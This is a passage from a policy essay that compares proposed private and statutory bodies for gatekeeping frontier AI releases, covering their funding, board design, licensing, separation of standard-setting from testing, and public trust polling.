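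A good private body can have this effect too. GAO found that the NRC had cut back one type of special inspection in 1982 because INPO was doing similar work. In about a dozen cases over two years, the NRC also decided not to issue a public safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry privately. Camacho reports that in 2026 the NRC's chair was defending plans for fewer inspections by arguing that the industry's own safety culture was strong. Each decision may have been sensible, but together they make the public more dependent on a body it can't inspect.

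The chemical industry's experience suggests the opposite. According to Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013), in *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, laws and regulations covered 13 per cent of the original activities of Responsible Care, the industry's voluntary programme, in 1988 and 75 per cent by 2002. The voluntary codes didn't prevent legislation, and they may have shown regulators what was practical. Once the law required most of the old codes, the industry association introduced compulsory outside audits from 2005. The auditors checked whether a company had a system for managing its environmental performance, not whether it had cut its emissions.

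SAFA's founders could make it more likely that SAFA leads to a law. They could write standards precise enough for Congress to adopt and give public officials the test data. They could also write SAFA's charter so that any power to hold up releases would lapse after three years unless Congress had authorised it. That would give founders who valued the arrangement a reason to ask for a law. It would also let them abandon the arrangement after three years, so they would need to keep publishing test results even if the power lapsed.

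Keeping SAFA out of lobbying would also help. The oil spill commission thought the American Petroleum Institute couldn't police drilling safety because it had long fought safety rules. If the people who ran SAFA also campaigned against AI bills, legislators would have good reason to treat its safety work as part of the campaign.

### Licensed private regulators

The remaining designs would give a private body legal authority from the start. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) proposes that governments create a market in regulation. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder who praised Hassabis's plan, first published the idea in 2019.

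They start from two problems. Governments lack the technical knowledge to write detailed rules for AI, but if industry writes the rules, private people make choices about values that ought to belong to the public. In their model, the government decides what regulation has to achieve, such as a maximum rate of fraudulent transactions at banks. Private regulators apply for a licence by showing that their methods achieve it. Companies must buy the services of a licensed regulator, and the government audits the regulators and can set rules for how they compete. A private regulator might, for example, build software that continuously samples a bank's transactions, which a public agency would be less likely to develop.

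The design would give private gatekeepers the statutory basis they lack. It also deals with private ownership fairly well, as long as the licensing rules stop AI developers from owning their regulators. Commercial interest is still a problem, because a regulator funded by fees needs customers, and customers may prefer a lenient regulator. Hadfield and Clark rely on government audits to prevent such leniency. Audits can work for bank fraud, which happens every day and leaves records.

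Disaster prevention is much harder to audit. Suppose a careful regulator leaves a 0.1 per cent chance of a catastrophe each year and a careless one leaves a 1 per cent chance. After ten years the careless regulator still has a 90 per cent chance of a clean record, compared with 99 per cent for the careful one, so the government could learn very little from results alone. It could instead have its own experts plant hidden dangers in some models, give those models to each regulator, and count how many of the dangers each one found. The government would need considerable expertise to do that, though less than to test every model.

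### Thomas's supervised body

Thomas would have Congress create a single self-regulatory organisation under a federal supervisor built from part of CAISI. Any company with a model trained using at least 10²⁶ calculations would have to join, a threshold only a handful had reached by July 2026. Models would have to pass safety tests before use, even inside the company. The supervisor would set the threshold for membership, so the established companies couldn't move it to suit themselves. It would also approve the organisation's rules and budget, and write a rule itself if the organisation didn't produce an adequate one by the deadline.

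Thomas pays most attention to the board. Independent members would outnumber industry members by two or three and serve staggered terms of more than four years. Only the board could remove them. Thomas thinks this would leave the organisation better protected from presidents than any agency is, now that the President can dismiss most agency heads. Developers would elect the industry members jointly, rather than each having a seat.

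New independent members would need majority support from both the industry members and the sitting independents. Thomas wants people whom the industry respects, but on a board with seven independent and five industry members, this rule would let three industry members keep out any independent candidate they thought too strict. The government could veto a candidate but couldn't put its own choice on the board. A better rule might let the industry object to a limited number of candidates and require it to give reasons.

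The money would come from a charge on companies that sell computing power, within limits set by statute. No developer could then threaten to withdraw its contribution after an unwelcome ruling. Google both sells computing power and builds models, but it would owe the charge whether or not its models passed.

Thomas's design therefore deals thoroughly with the lack of a statute and reduces the problem of commercial interest. It also leaves the founders with little of what owners normally have, apart from their influence over appointments. It would still have to survive the constitutional challenges that other private regulators face. Congress would have to enact it, although Thomas would let the President start with a voluntary version and require federal agencies to buy only from developers that met its standards.

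### Separating the standard from the test

Former chief AI officials of the National Security Agency and the government's standards institute helped write the Council on Foreign Relations paper. The paper accepts that a body modelled on FINRA could work, but its rule against industry money for safety standards is part of a plan to divide that body's job. One organisation would set the standard, another, such as the engineering group MLCommons, would build shared testing tools, and a third would evaluate the models.

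Separating standard-setting from testing makes it harder to cheat by relaxing a standard after a model fails. Suppose a founder's model fails a test a week before its launch. A body that both sets the standard and runs the test can quietly decide that the standard was too strict. If another organisation sets the standard, the evaluators have to report the failure or ask that organisation to change the standard, and outsiders are more likely to notice.

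Of the three designs, this one deals best with commercial interest, at least in setting the standard. It also makes ownership less important, since it would matter less if developers owned the testing tools than if they owned the definition of "safe". It would still need a statute, because three private organisations would have no right to stop an outsider's release, however well they divided the work. Congress could combine this separation with Thomas's supervisor, or with Hadfield and Clark's licensed regulators as the evaluators.

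### Whom the public trusts

Buchanan and Keohane point out that public trust differs from the right to rule. People may trust a body that doesn't deserve it. But a gatekeeper that few people trust will struggle to get its decisions accepted, especially when it says a popular model is too dangerous to release.

In *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the Pew Research Center reported that 59 per cent of U.S. adults had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 62 per cent had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it effectively. SAFA's defenders can fairly say that making a public agency the gatekeeper wouldn't win over most people.

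Americans seem to want public rules for AI and independent testers. In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a research group on technology and security, 80 per cent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety even if they slowed development. Asked who should test AI systems, 72 per cent chose independent experts, more than chose the government or the companies. These preferences are closer to the three legal designs than to a body that developers run, though the survey came before the plan for SAFA, and some people might have counted its auditors as independent.

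People also care about more than catastrophes. The Council on Foreign Relations paper argues that the public probably would not trust a body that measured only what companies and security agencies fear and ignored jobs, privacy and inequality. A narrow task makes an unelected gatekeeper easier to justify, but it also leaves out much of what worries people, and elected politicians would have to deal with the rest.

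An American body would also face distrust abroad. Across 25 countries that Pew surveyed in 2025, a median of 37 per cent of adults trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with 53 per cent for the European Union. Thomas hopes that countries will eventually test their own companies' models and accept one another's approvals. But a foreign government would struggle to justify to its voters why it had accepted three American companies' assurances about their own products.
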